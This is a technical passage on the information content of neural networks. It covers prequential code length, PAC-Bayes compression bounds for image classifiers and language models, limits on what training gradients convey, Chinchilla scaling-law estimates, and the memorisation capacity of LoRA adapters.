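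Large networks often waste bits in this way at the start. In Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 run, the network began to beat uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its earlier mistakes had added so many bits that the total message stayed longer than the uniform code until about 5,000 images. Bits beyond log₂ 10 per label can't be information about the labels, since each label contains at most log₂ 10 bits. Letting the sender and receiver switch between several networks, or between copies of one network at different stages of training, shortened the message.

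Extra passes through the data leave L_preq unchanged, but they change the loss subtracted from it. Regret keeps growing as long as training loss falls, so it also includes memorisation from later passes. EDL grows only while test loss falls, and it shrinks if the network overfits. Researchers who stop training at different points will therefore report different numbers from the same first-pass loss curve.

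These counts exclude information about the inputs, because the receiver already has them. An image classifier may store a good deal about what its training images look like, but none of that is in the message. This gap is mostly absent for language models, because each token is a label for the tokens before it, so the loss curve of a pretraining run covers the whole text.

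## Compressed model size and PAC-Bayes bounds

The loss curve gives a description length without anyone writing out the weights. Researchers also compress the weights themselves, far more than saving disk space would require, because a short description helps predict how a network will do on new data. If a network fits its training data and has a short description, a theorem guarantees that it will do nearly as well on new data from the same source.

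### Why a short description limits overfitting

If someone chooses a classifier before looking at any data and then tests it on 10,000 random examples, its error rate on them should be close to its true error rate, the rate over all examples the source could produce. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the true rate is at least 10 percentage points higher than the measured rate is at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷.

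Training chooses a network after looking at the examples, so it may choose one that fits them by luck. The theorem accounts for this by counting the candidates. At most 2¹⁰⁰ networks, or about 10³⁰, can have a 100-bit description. For each one, the chance that its true error is at least 10 points above its training error is at most 10⁻⁸⁷, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 10³⁰ × 10⁻⁸⁷, or 10⁻⁵⁷. With 1,000-bit descriptions there are up to 10³⁰¹ candidates, the product is far greater than 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees a gap below 10 points. It still guarantees a gap below 19 points with 95% probability.

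Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove the general version by giving each network h a share of the allowed failure probability, in proportion to a prior P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

R(h) is the expected loss on new data and R̂(h) is the average loss on the m independent training examples. Δ is the width of the loss's range, which is 1 for an error rate. The analyst has to fix P before looking at the m examples.

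A code that describes network h in L bits defines a prior with P(h) = 2⁻ᴸ, so ln(1/P(h)) is L ln 2, or about 0.69 L. Marking where the description ends adds fewer than 100 bits, even for a file of many gigabytes. For 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the following gaps between training error and true error.

| Description length (bits) | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
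| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 |
| 3,000 | 13 |
| 30,000 | 42 |
| 173,000 | 100 |

For long descriptions, the gap depends almost entirely on the number of bits per training example. It reaches 100 points at 2.9 bits per example, and staying within 10 points requires at most 0.029 bits per example. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. The bound that Bernstein and Yue use gives smaller gaps for the same number of bits, but it covers only networks that fit every training example.

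### The PAC-Bayes form

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound covers a distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. For losses between 0 and 1, one version is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(D(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2m))/δ)) / (2m)],

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are averages over networks drawn from Q. Training may shape Q in any way, but P has to stay independent of the m examples.

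If Q puts all its probability on one network h, D(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), and the formula is almost the same as the previous one. If Q spreads over many networks, D(Q‖P) is the code length for sending noisy weights, and the guarantee applies to the average over networks drawn from Q, not to any particular set of weights.

A tighter version of the bound has no square root. It treats the training error and the true error as the biases of two coins, and limits the KL divergence between the coins to (D(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2m))/δ))/m. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses an equivalent form. The improvement is largest when the training error is low. For a 3,000-bit network that gets 4% of 60,000 training examples wrong, the guaranteed maximum true error is 17.2% with the square-root version and 11.4% with the tighter one.

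### From a trained network to a guarantee

The work by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues on language models illustrates the full procedure. Their main network used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters.

1. Fix the code in advance. The sender and receiver agree on the architecture, a random seed for the initial weights, and a rule that turns a short list of numbers into a change to those weights. The list had 5,000 to 200,000 entries. A fixed random projection expanded it into low-rank adapter matrices, a method they call SubLoRA.
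2. Train only the numbers in the list, then round them to 11 or 17 levels while training continues, so that the network can adjust to the rounding.
3. Count the bits. An arithmetic coder gives common levels short code words and rare levels long ones.
4. Pay for the decoder. The receiver needs the values of the levels and every setting that the analyst chose by comparing results. The grid of settings had 576 combinations, so naming one takes about 9 bits. The architecture, the seed and the decompression program add nothing, because the analyst fixed them before training. A decompressor written around the trained network would have to go into the count.
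5. Measure the loss of the compressed network on the training data and put both numbers into the bound. They used a random sample of 10,000 documents and added a small allowance for sampling error.

The analyst then repeats the procedure with lists of different lengths and reports the lowest bound. A longer list lowers the training loss but raises the penalty. The bound applies to the compressed network, which may behave quite differently from one trained normally.

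### Image classifiers

Most classical bounds are vacuous for networks with more parameters than training examples. In 2001, Langford and Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks with millions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of examples. They optimised the bound directly to find a distribution Q with both low training error and low KL divergence from the prior.

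Compression made the approach work on larger datasets. The table compares results from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch et al., 2018) and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2022). ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 possible labels.

| Dataset | Work | Compressed size | Guaranteed error rate |
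|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | 6.23 KB | at most 46% |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | 0.38 KB | at most 11.55% |
| ImageNet | Zhou and colleagues | 358 KB | at most 96.5% |
| ImageNet | Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | 46.3 KB | at most 94.1% |

The smaller MNIST network takes about 3,000 bits, while writing out the MNIST labels takes 199,000. Blier and Ollivier's best prequential message takes 4,100 bits, but that message includes the labels. The tighter PAC-Bayes formula implies that a 3,000-bit network with an error bound of 11.55% gets about 4% of its training images wrong. Correcting those mistakes would take roughly 22,000 more bits, so sending the labels with this network would take several times as many bits as the prequential message.

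The ImageNet figures depend even more on training error. At 46.3 KB the square-root formula gives a gap of about 32 points, so an error limit of 94.1% implies that the compressed network misclassified more than 60% of its training images. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures, objects that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than explaining why the original network generalizes. The objection holds for the original network, whose training error was probably much lower.

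The critique also reports that the KL divergence in these bounds hardly changes as the training set grows. This could mean that the network has learned a rule instead of memorising labels, but the KL divergence would also stay nearly constant if the compressor always wrote out the same number of values.

### Language models, document by document

Text creates two new problems for the bound. Tokens in the same passage depend on each other, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated each document as one example. The loss on a token also has no upper limit, because a network can give the correct token a probability close to zero. They solved this by mixing the predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With 50,257 possible tokens and α = 0.1, the loss varies by at most 18.8 bits, and this range multiplies the whole penalty.

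The table gives their results for the 124-million-parameter architecture in bits per token.

| Method | Upper limit from the bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank adapters only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, then rounding | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

Even with the longest list and the most levels, the SubLoRA description takes about 820,000 bits, or less than 0.007 bits per parameter. The network with the best guarantee produced mostly articles, prepositions and punctuation in no grammatical order, while the ordinary network wrote readable text but had no useful guarantee.

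Larger architectures, with 354 to 849 million parameters, had slightly better bounds of 11.95 to 12.10. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues conclude that larger models find simpler representations of the data. But the differences are small, and all of these larger models had either 25,000 or 50,000 trainable values. This kept the description length about the same by design, so any improvement came from a slightly better fit with the same number of bits.

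### Counting tokens as examples

OpenWebText, their training set, has about nine billion tokens but only millions of documents, so a bound that counted tokens as examples could allow far longer descriptions. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived such a bound, allowing for dependence between tokens, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. For a fixed network, they compare the loss on each token with the average loss over the tokens the data source could have produced after the same preceding text. The difference is zero on average whatever came before, so they can use Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's result to sequences with this property.

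The longer descriptions made it possible to use ordinary trained models, compressed only by rounding. GPT-2 small had a limit of 7.61 bits per token and still wrote readable text. For the LLaMA2 models, Lotfi and colleagues used publicly available rounded versions and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table gives the limits in bits per token, compared with 14.97 for guessing.

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
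|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

The summary of the 2-bit results lists 6.39 for the largest model instead of 6.14. With either value, the models rank in the reverse order of their actual quality. The 70-billion-parameter model had a lower training loss than the smaller ones, but at 2 bits per weight its file takes about 140 billion bits, ten times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model's file.

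These limits are better than those for simple word statistics. Lotfi and colleagues applied the same bound to tables of how often each token follows the ones before it. On OpenWebText, the bound was 10.5 bits for a table based on one preceding token. It rose to 15.3 bits for a table based on two, because that table takes so many bits to describe.

The token-level guarantee is narrower than the document-level one because it covers only new tokens that follow passages in the training set. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the next token is often hard to predict even after a familiar passage, so a network can't do well by repeating what it has memorised. They estimated the quantity in the bound for GPT-2 models by drawing new tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other language tasks. The correlation is based on only four sizes of GPT-2.

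### Three bits per parameter and twenty tokens

In the bounds so far, the gap grows as the square root of the description length per example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a token-level bound whose largest term grows in direct proportion to it. This gives a smaller gap when there are few bits per token. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and b bits per parameter, they define the complexity as

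C = (N/D) × b × ln 2,

plus a negligible term for the failure probability. The loss of the rounded and smoothed model is then at most the original model's training loss plus

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding),

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2C) term is the cost of mixing in uniform guesses.

The worked example uses b = 3 and one parameter per 20 training tokens, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling laws estimate to be best for a fixed amount of computation. C is then about 1/9, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln V is about 11.

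| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.10 |
| Guaranteed gap | about 1.8 |

Training loss is around 2 nats per token, so the model's expected loss is at most 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. In the earlier token-level bound, the main term alone would be at least 2.5 nats. The real gap between training and expected loss is far smaller than either bound allows. Finzi and colleagues note that for models trained in about one pass, this gap tends to be extremely small compared with the rest of the loss.

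The bound was evaluated on Pythia models rounded to 4 bits, excluding the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not round properly. The bound improved with model size because larger models had lower training loss, less variation in the loss and less damage from rounding. The two largest terms, from complexity and smoothing, stayed constant because the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed. A different limit, calculated from the loss curve, grows more slowly than the amount of data.

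At 20 training tokens per parameter, the guarantee doesn't need much compression. With 16 bits per parameter and no rounding, the same formula gives a gap of about 7 nats, and adding a training loss of 2 keeps the total below 11. The model file then takes only 0.8 bits per training token, so much of the guarantee comes from having plenty of data.

### What a compressed size limits

For a model with 70 billion parameters, 3 bits per parameter comes to 210 billion bits. This size, achieved with one compressor, is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to reach that model's performance. Another compressor might need far fewer, and no general procedure can find the shortest possible description, so a long description is weak evidence that a network contains much information.

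A network's compressed size does not measure how much training wrote into the weights, since a randomly initialised network rounded to 3 bits per parameter can take as many bits as a trained one. The original network can also contain information that the compressed one has lost. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on number sequences that followed short rules, and separately on random ones. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the networks lost the random sequences much sooner than the rule-based ones. A compressed model that keeps most of its performance may therefore have lost many memorised details, because losing them adds little to the average loss. Capacity tests with random data measure this kind of memorisation.

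### Priors that have seen data

The prior has to be independent of the examples used in the bound, but it can depend on other data. An analyst can split the training set in half, train a network on the first half, and use that network as the starting point of the code. The bound then counts only the changes made afterwards, and m is the number of examples in the second half.

For example, suppose a network trained on 60,000 images takes 3,000 bits to describe relative to a random initialization, but only 300 bits relative to a network trained on the first 30,000 images. The square-root penalty falls from 13 percentage points to 6, although the final network is the same. The other 2,700 bits came from the first half of the data and are now part of the prior, so the bound does not count them.

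Pretraining has the same effect on a larger scale. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 and a randomly initialised one on two yes-or-no tasks, each with 30,000 trainable values. For judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the error bound was 35.3% for the pretrained network and 71.7% for the random one, compared with 50% for guessing. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, the bounds were 38.9% and 53.4%. With the same number of trainable values, the pretrained network fitted the tasks better because it already contained useful information about English.

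The bounds for language-model judges, which label another model's responses as safe or unsafe, treat almost all of the judge's weights as part of the agreed decoder. Lamb and colleagues froze the weights of five existing judges of up to 8 billion parameters and trained small adapters on four datasets of 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. Only the adapter's bits enter the bound, because the decoder already contains the frozen weights.

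The smallest adapter has one trainable number for each of the 32 layers in an 8-billion-parameter judge, which takes 64 bits at 2 bits per number. The usual format also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, for a total of 576 bits. Lamb and colleagues used one scale for all the layers and reduced the total to 80 bits. Including the bits that mark where the description ends, the square-root penalty in the bound is about 21 percentage points for 792 examples and 1 percentage point for 300,567.

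On the largest dataset, adapters of this type had guaranteed error rates of 16.9% to 22.6%. Their test error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than those of ordinary LoRA adapters. The ordinary adapters took 0.8 million to 28 million bits and got only vacuous bounds, as expected from the limit of 2.9 bits per example. On the two larger datasets, 4 bits per value gave better average bounds than the heavier compression of 2 bits, because the extra errors from rounding outweighed the benefit of the shorter description.

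The smallest adapter can store at most 80 bits about its training examples, but it is only a tiny part of the judge, whose frozen model takes about 128 billion bits at 16-bit precision. The bound holds only if nobody used any of the labelled examples to build the frozen model. Otherwise, the decoder would contain information about them.

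## How much a training token can convey in pretraining

The compressed size of a trained network gives one limit on the information in its weights, and the way information reaches the weights during training gives another. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the network processes an enormous amount of text once or a few times. Each token can change the weights only through its gradient, so a limit on how much information one gradient can convey also limits how much a whole run can write into the weights.

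### One token through one update

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2, so the loss on that token is 1 bit. To find the gradient, the computer takes the predicted probability of every possible next token and subtracts 1 from the probability of the correct token. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to these differences. If the network had given "Paris" a probability of 0.999, all the differences would be close to zero and the weights would hardly move.

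The gradient depends only on the old weights, the preceding text and the next token. Someone who already has the old weights and the preceding text can learn nothing from the new weights except which token came next. They could record that token using the network's own predictions, at a cost equal to the loss, and they might know a shorter code. On average, then,

I(new weights; token | old weights, preceding text) ≤ H(token | old weights, preceding text) ≤ loss in bits,

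where the vertical bar means "given". Like the limit of one bit per binary label, this limit can fail for a single token but not for the average.

An update from one token can come close to the limit, because an observer could calculate the gradient for every possible token and see which one matches the update. Real updates average the gradients of many tokens, which makes each token's contribution harder to identify. The limit for the whole batch is the total loss on its tokens.

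*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At a loss of about 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, those tokens could convey about 4 trillion bits, or 58 per parameter. Stored at 16 bits each, the weights take up only 1.12 trillion bits, so the model can't have kept much more than a quarter of the 4 trillion. Most of those 4 trillion bits are also useless for predicting other text, because they record choices of wording that no reader could have predicted.

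### Adding up the steps

The chain rule of mutual information splits the information in a sequence of weights into what the first update conveys, plus what the second conveys to someone who already has the first, and so on. The final weights can't contain more information than the whole sequence. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits Pensia, Jog and Loh with first noticing, in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (2018), that this rule suits algorithms that learn in steps well.

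They studied training that adds random noise to every update. Each step moves the d weights by a total distance of at most ηL, where η is the step size and L is the largest possible length of the gradient. It then adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. Provided that the choice of examples does not depend on the weights, the information that the final weights W contain about the training set S satisfies

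I(S; W) ≤ Σ (d/2) log₂(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)),

where the sum runs over the steps, and η and σ can change from step to step. Each term is the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, with the gradient step as the signal.

For a network with a million weights, a step as long as the noise on a single weight conveys at most 0.72 bits. A step ten times as long conveys at most 72 bits, though it is only a hundredth as long as the noise vector. When the noise vector is this much longer than the step, the limit hardly depends on the number of weights.

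Pensia and colleagues consider a common recipe in which the step size at step t is c/t and the noise variance equals the step size. With c and the gradient bound L both equal to 1, the weights hold at most 10.7 bits about the training data after a million steps. The figure is so low because the noise on each weight at step t is at least √t times as large as the whole gradient step, so the network could learn very little.

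Ordinary gradient descent adds no noise, and Pensia and colleagues say their results do not apply to it. Every term in the sum grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

### When the mutual information is infinite

Without noise, the mutual information between the training data and the weights can be infinite, because real numbers have infinitely many digits. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) shows that this happens even for an algorithm that only outputs the average of its inputs, though such an algorithm may still do well on new data.

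Conditional mutual information measures how well someone could recognise the training examples, instead of how much of them someone could reconstruct. The analyst draws n pairs of examples and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which one goes into the training set. An observer gets all 2n examples and the trained weights. The measure is the number of bits that the weights reveal about the coin tosses. It can't exceed n bits, because the tosses are independent of the examples and have an entropy of n bits (*Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, 2021). A network that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the others scores k bits.

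This quantity also limits overfitting. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap between training loss and true loss is at most √(2C/n), where C is the conditional mutual information in nats and n is the number of training examples. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when C is below about 0.72 bits per example.

For a language model, the cap depends on what counts as an example. Chinchilla's training data included about 1.1 billion documents, based on the sizes and sampling rates in Hoffmann et al. If each document is an example, the cap of one bit per example comes to 0.016 bits per parameter. The average document had about 1,200 tokens and a total loss of about 3,500 bits, but a model could reach the cap by remembering one distinctive phrase from each. Conditional mutual information therefore measures how recognisable the training set is, and is a poor guide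 to how much of the text the weights contain.

Text has finitely many possible tokens, so its mutual information with the weights is always finite, but the only general limits on it are the entropy of the text and the size of the weight file. Another approach leaves the training run unchanged and adds noise only in the proof. The analyst imagines a noisy copy of the weights that receives the same gradients, bounds the information in that copy, and adds a penalty for how much the noise changes the loss. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, extends this method to noise that adapts to earlier steps. The resulting count describes the noisy copy, not the exact weights, because it leaves out digits that the noise would wipe out.

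### The loss formula and the best ratio of tokens to parameters

The loss curve gives a more useful total for pretraining, because it separates what the network has learned from the part of the text that stays unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss in nats per token with

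L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, the second term is the cost of having a finite network, and the third is the cost of having seen finite data.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, balancing the last two terms gives the lowest loss. When α and β are equal, the best N and D grow in the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues found this proportional growth by three methods and trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size.

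The formula's 2022 constants needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a published plot by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The 2022 constants fitted these points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. Part of the misfit came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text. The rest came from a fitting program that stopped too early, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The refitted formula gives a ratio of about 20.

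The early stop had also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent that governs how the best model size grows with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. A separate reconstruction in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide instead of 0.001.

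### From the formula to a total

The count needed here is the prequential code length minus D times the final loss. If L(N, k) stands for the loss after k tokens, this is the sum of L(N, k) − L(N, D) over all D tokens. E and A/N^α appear in both losses and cancel. The sum of B/k^β is about B × D^(1−β)/(1−β), and subtracting the final data term D times removes B × D^(1−β). What remains is

summed excess loss ≈ β/(1−β) × B × D^(1−β).

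With the refitted constants, the data term for Chinchilla at the end of training is 2,085 divided by (1.4 trillion)^0.3658, or 0.075 nats. Multiplying by β/(1−β) = 0.577 gives 0.043 nats, or 0.063 bits per token. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, that comes to 88 billion bits, or 1.25 bits per parameter.

| Constants | β | Data term at the end (nats per token) | Total (billion bits) | Bits per parameter |
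|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded as published | 0.28 | 0.163 | 128 | 1.83 |
| 2022, unrounded | 0.2849 | 0.142 | 114 | 1.64 |
| 2024 refit | 0.3658 | 0.075 | 88 | 1.25 |

The fits differ mainly in E, the unavoidable part of the loss. E is 0.12 nats lower with the 2022 constants than in the refit, so more of the remaining loss counts as due to a shortage of data. The total is also an extrapolation, because Chinchilla had more than four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit.

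All three totals are about 2% to 3% of the 4 trillion bits that the tokens could have conveyed. They fall within the 55 to 252 billion bits that capacity tests suggest for a model of this size.

The loss in the formula is the loss on text the network has not yet trained on, so the total corresponds to excess description length, not regret. If Chinchilla's loss were 0.01 bits per token lower on its own training text than on new text, regret would exceed excess description length by 14 billion bits, or 0.2 bits per parameter.

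The choice of which loss to subtract matters more. Surplus description length subtracts the lowest reachable loss, E + A/N^α, instead of the final loss. This changes the factor β/(1−β) to 1/(1−β), which raises the refitted total to 3.4 bits per parameter and the unrounded 2022 total to 5.7. The additional bits come from the gap between the final network's loss and that lowest loss, so they describe what the network has not yet learned.

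### Many separate runs and one long run

The formula gives the final loss of separate runs, each planned for its own number of tokens, so the derivation makes an approximation when it treats the formula as the loss curve of one long run. Training recipes lower the step size towards the end of a run, and much of the final improvement comes from those small steps. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run with the same number of tokens. The real loss curve therefore lies above the formula for most of the run, and its summed excess is larger.

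The formula describes a code that someone could use in principle. Before sending each token, the sender and receiver would train a new network from scratch on all the text sent so far, with a schedule of the right length. This is the block-by-block code of Blier and Ollivier with blocks of one token. Retraining only when the amount of text had doubled would take less computation. The shorter runs would together take about as much computation as the main one, and by the refitted formula the total would rise from 1.25 to 1.76 bits per parameter.

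The power law also fails at the very start of training, where it gives a loss far above that of random guessing. This matters little, because it affects only roughly the first three million tokens, which contribute less than a thousandth of the total.

### Measured loss curves for Pythia

Finzi and colleagues summed the excess loss along the actual training curves of the Pythia models. They stopped each curve where the model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the totals with 6 × 10⁵ × N^(0.5 ± 0.1) bits. The number of tokens is proportional to N at these points, so the information grows as about the square root of both. Their estimate from the refitted scaling law has an exponent of 0.63. (Their printed version of the limit omits the factor B, which does not affect the exponent but would make the total 2,085 times too small.)

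The table compares their fit with the refitted Chinchilla formula at 20 tokens per parameter. The last row extends the Pythia fit well beyond the largest model in the family.

| Parameters | Chinchilla formula (bits per parameter) | Pythia fit (bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9 | 19 |
| 12 billion | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 70 billion | 1.25 | 2.3 |

The Pythia totals are probably higher partly because they come from single long runs, though the data and the training recipe also differed. At a billion parameters, 19 bits per weight is more than a 16-bit weight can hold, so some of those bits must come from slow learning rather than information the weights kept. For every Pythia model, rounding the weights to a few bits gives a shorter description than the loss curve does. Finzi and colleagues expect the reverse for larger models, starting at about 20 billion parameters according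 to their text and about 30 billion according to a figure caption.

They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, to argue that the summed excess measures information in the model. The information in the weights is, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program for the text and weights together minus the length of the shortest program for the text given the weights. The length of the prequential code is an upper bound on the first length. For the second, they use the code length of the text under the final network, but if a shorter program exists, they subtract too much. They acknowledge that this step is an estimate, not a strict bound.

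The exact weights may well contain more information, in low-order digits that identify the text without affecting the predictions. Yang and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a nearly perfect fit, and a pretrained language model still has a loss of nearly 3 bits per token. They note that large-scale pretraining strains this assumption.

### Repeated text

An update on repeated text can still convey information, but at most what the network has not yet learned about that text. Suppose a random token contains 11 bits and the first pass stores 2 of them. The loss on the second pass is then 9 bits, so the second update can convey at most 9 more. Adding the losses from both passes would give 20 bits, which overcounts the token's 11. The total loss on the first pass therefore limits what the weights can store about the text, however many passes follow.

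Extra passes bring the network closer to that limit, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments. Repetition adds far less when the noise is heavy. In the recipe Pensia and colleagues describe, ten passes through a million examples raise the limit from 10.7 bits to 12.3.

Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the largest web collection 1.24 times, but used only part of the books, news and code, so about 9% of its tokens were repeats. Counting only the distinct tokens lowers the refitted total from 1.25 to about 1.18 bits per parameter, which is a slight underestimate because the network still learns something from repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues expect their scaling results to hold on other datasets only when training makes no more than one pass through the data, so the formula is a poor guide for runs that repeat most of their text many times.

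### More tokens per parameter

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not account for the compute needed to run the model after training, which is lower for a smaller model. Finzi and colleagues note that the developers of many open models consider this and so train on more tokens per parameter. The table applies the refitted formula to three real models and to two hypothetical ones trained this way. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model from 2020.

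| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Total (billion bits) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 33 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 33 | 0.19 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 88 | 1.25 |
| Imaginary large model | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 200 | 377 | 5.4 |
| Imaginary small model | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 377 | 54 |

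By this count, Chinchilla's weights took in 2.7 times as many useful bits as Gopher's, with a quarter as many parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 7.4 trillion training tokens, or 106 tokens per parameter, for the count to pass the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured with random strings.

The two imaginary models get the same total because the data term in the formula does not contain N. That total can't be right for the information in both models' weights, because it gives the small model 54 bits per parameter. Its file stores only 16 bits per parameter, and the classical formula of half a logarithm per parameter gives only 22 for 14 trillion tokens. For a small model trained on this much text, the measured capacity and the file size give tighter limits than the loss curve does.

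## How much fine-tuning and reinforcement learning write

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset to give it a particular skill or style. Someone who has the pretrained model needs only a description of the change in the weights to reconstruct the fine-tuned one. Because the pretrained model already predicts text well, the new data add only the information that it could not predict.

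Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 questions, and encoding each answer takes 10 bits using the predictions of a network with random weights. With a pretrained model that gives every correct answer a probability of 87%, it takes only 0.2 bits. On average, fine-tuning the pretrained model on this set can write at most 200 bits into its weights, compared with 10,000 for the random network.

Pretraining can also increase the code length of new data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that random strings of 704 bits had an average code length of 1,068 bits under the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The code is longer because the model's predictions follow the patterns of real text. Training on the strings has to remove these extra 364 bits before the test counts any information as stored.

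Chlon and Huang (2026) prove in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that the bits a fine-tuned model saves on a new question equal, on average, the information its weights store about the answer, plus a "prior repair", minus a decoding loss. For example, a model might face multiple-choice questions with four equally common answers and put half its probability on replies that are not one of the four letters. Each correct letter then has a probability of 1/8 and takes 3 bits to encode. Training that teaches only the format reduces this to 2 bits. The 1 bit saved is prior repair, because the weights still contain nothing about any particular answer. If the weights also come to determine the answers, they store 2 bits per question and the total saving rises to 3 bits. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of only one half loses 1 of those bits in decoding.

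Knowing the answer format alone saves 10,000 bits over 10,000 questions, although an instruction to answer with one letter takes a few dozen bits to write down. A very small change to the model can therefore save many bits on the data.

### How much an adapter can store

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with fewer resources, freezes the pretrained weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and a rank-16 correction has 131,072.

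*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* applies the random-string capacity test to LoRA adapters. The main experiments trained adapters for 256,000 steps on a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters.

| What the experimenters trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
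| Rank-5 adapter, MLP layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 trained vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.19 |

After 16,000 steps, the readings were 14% to 34% lower and still rising slowly, so they are lower limits. Two rank-1 adapters on larger models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter.

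An adapter's location matters as well as its size. An adapter on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as one of nearly the same size on the attention layers, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports a similar difference with real fine-tuning data, where an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million.

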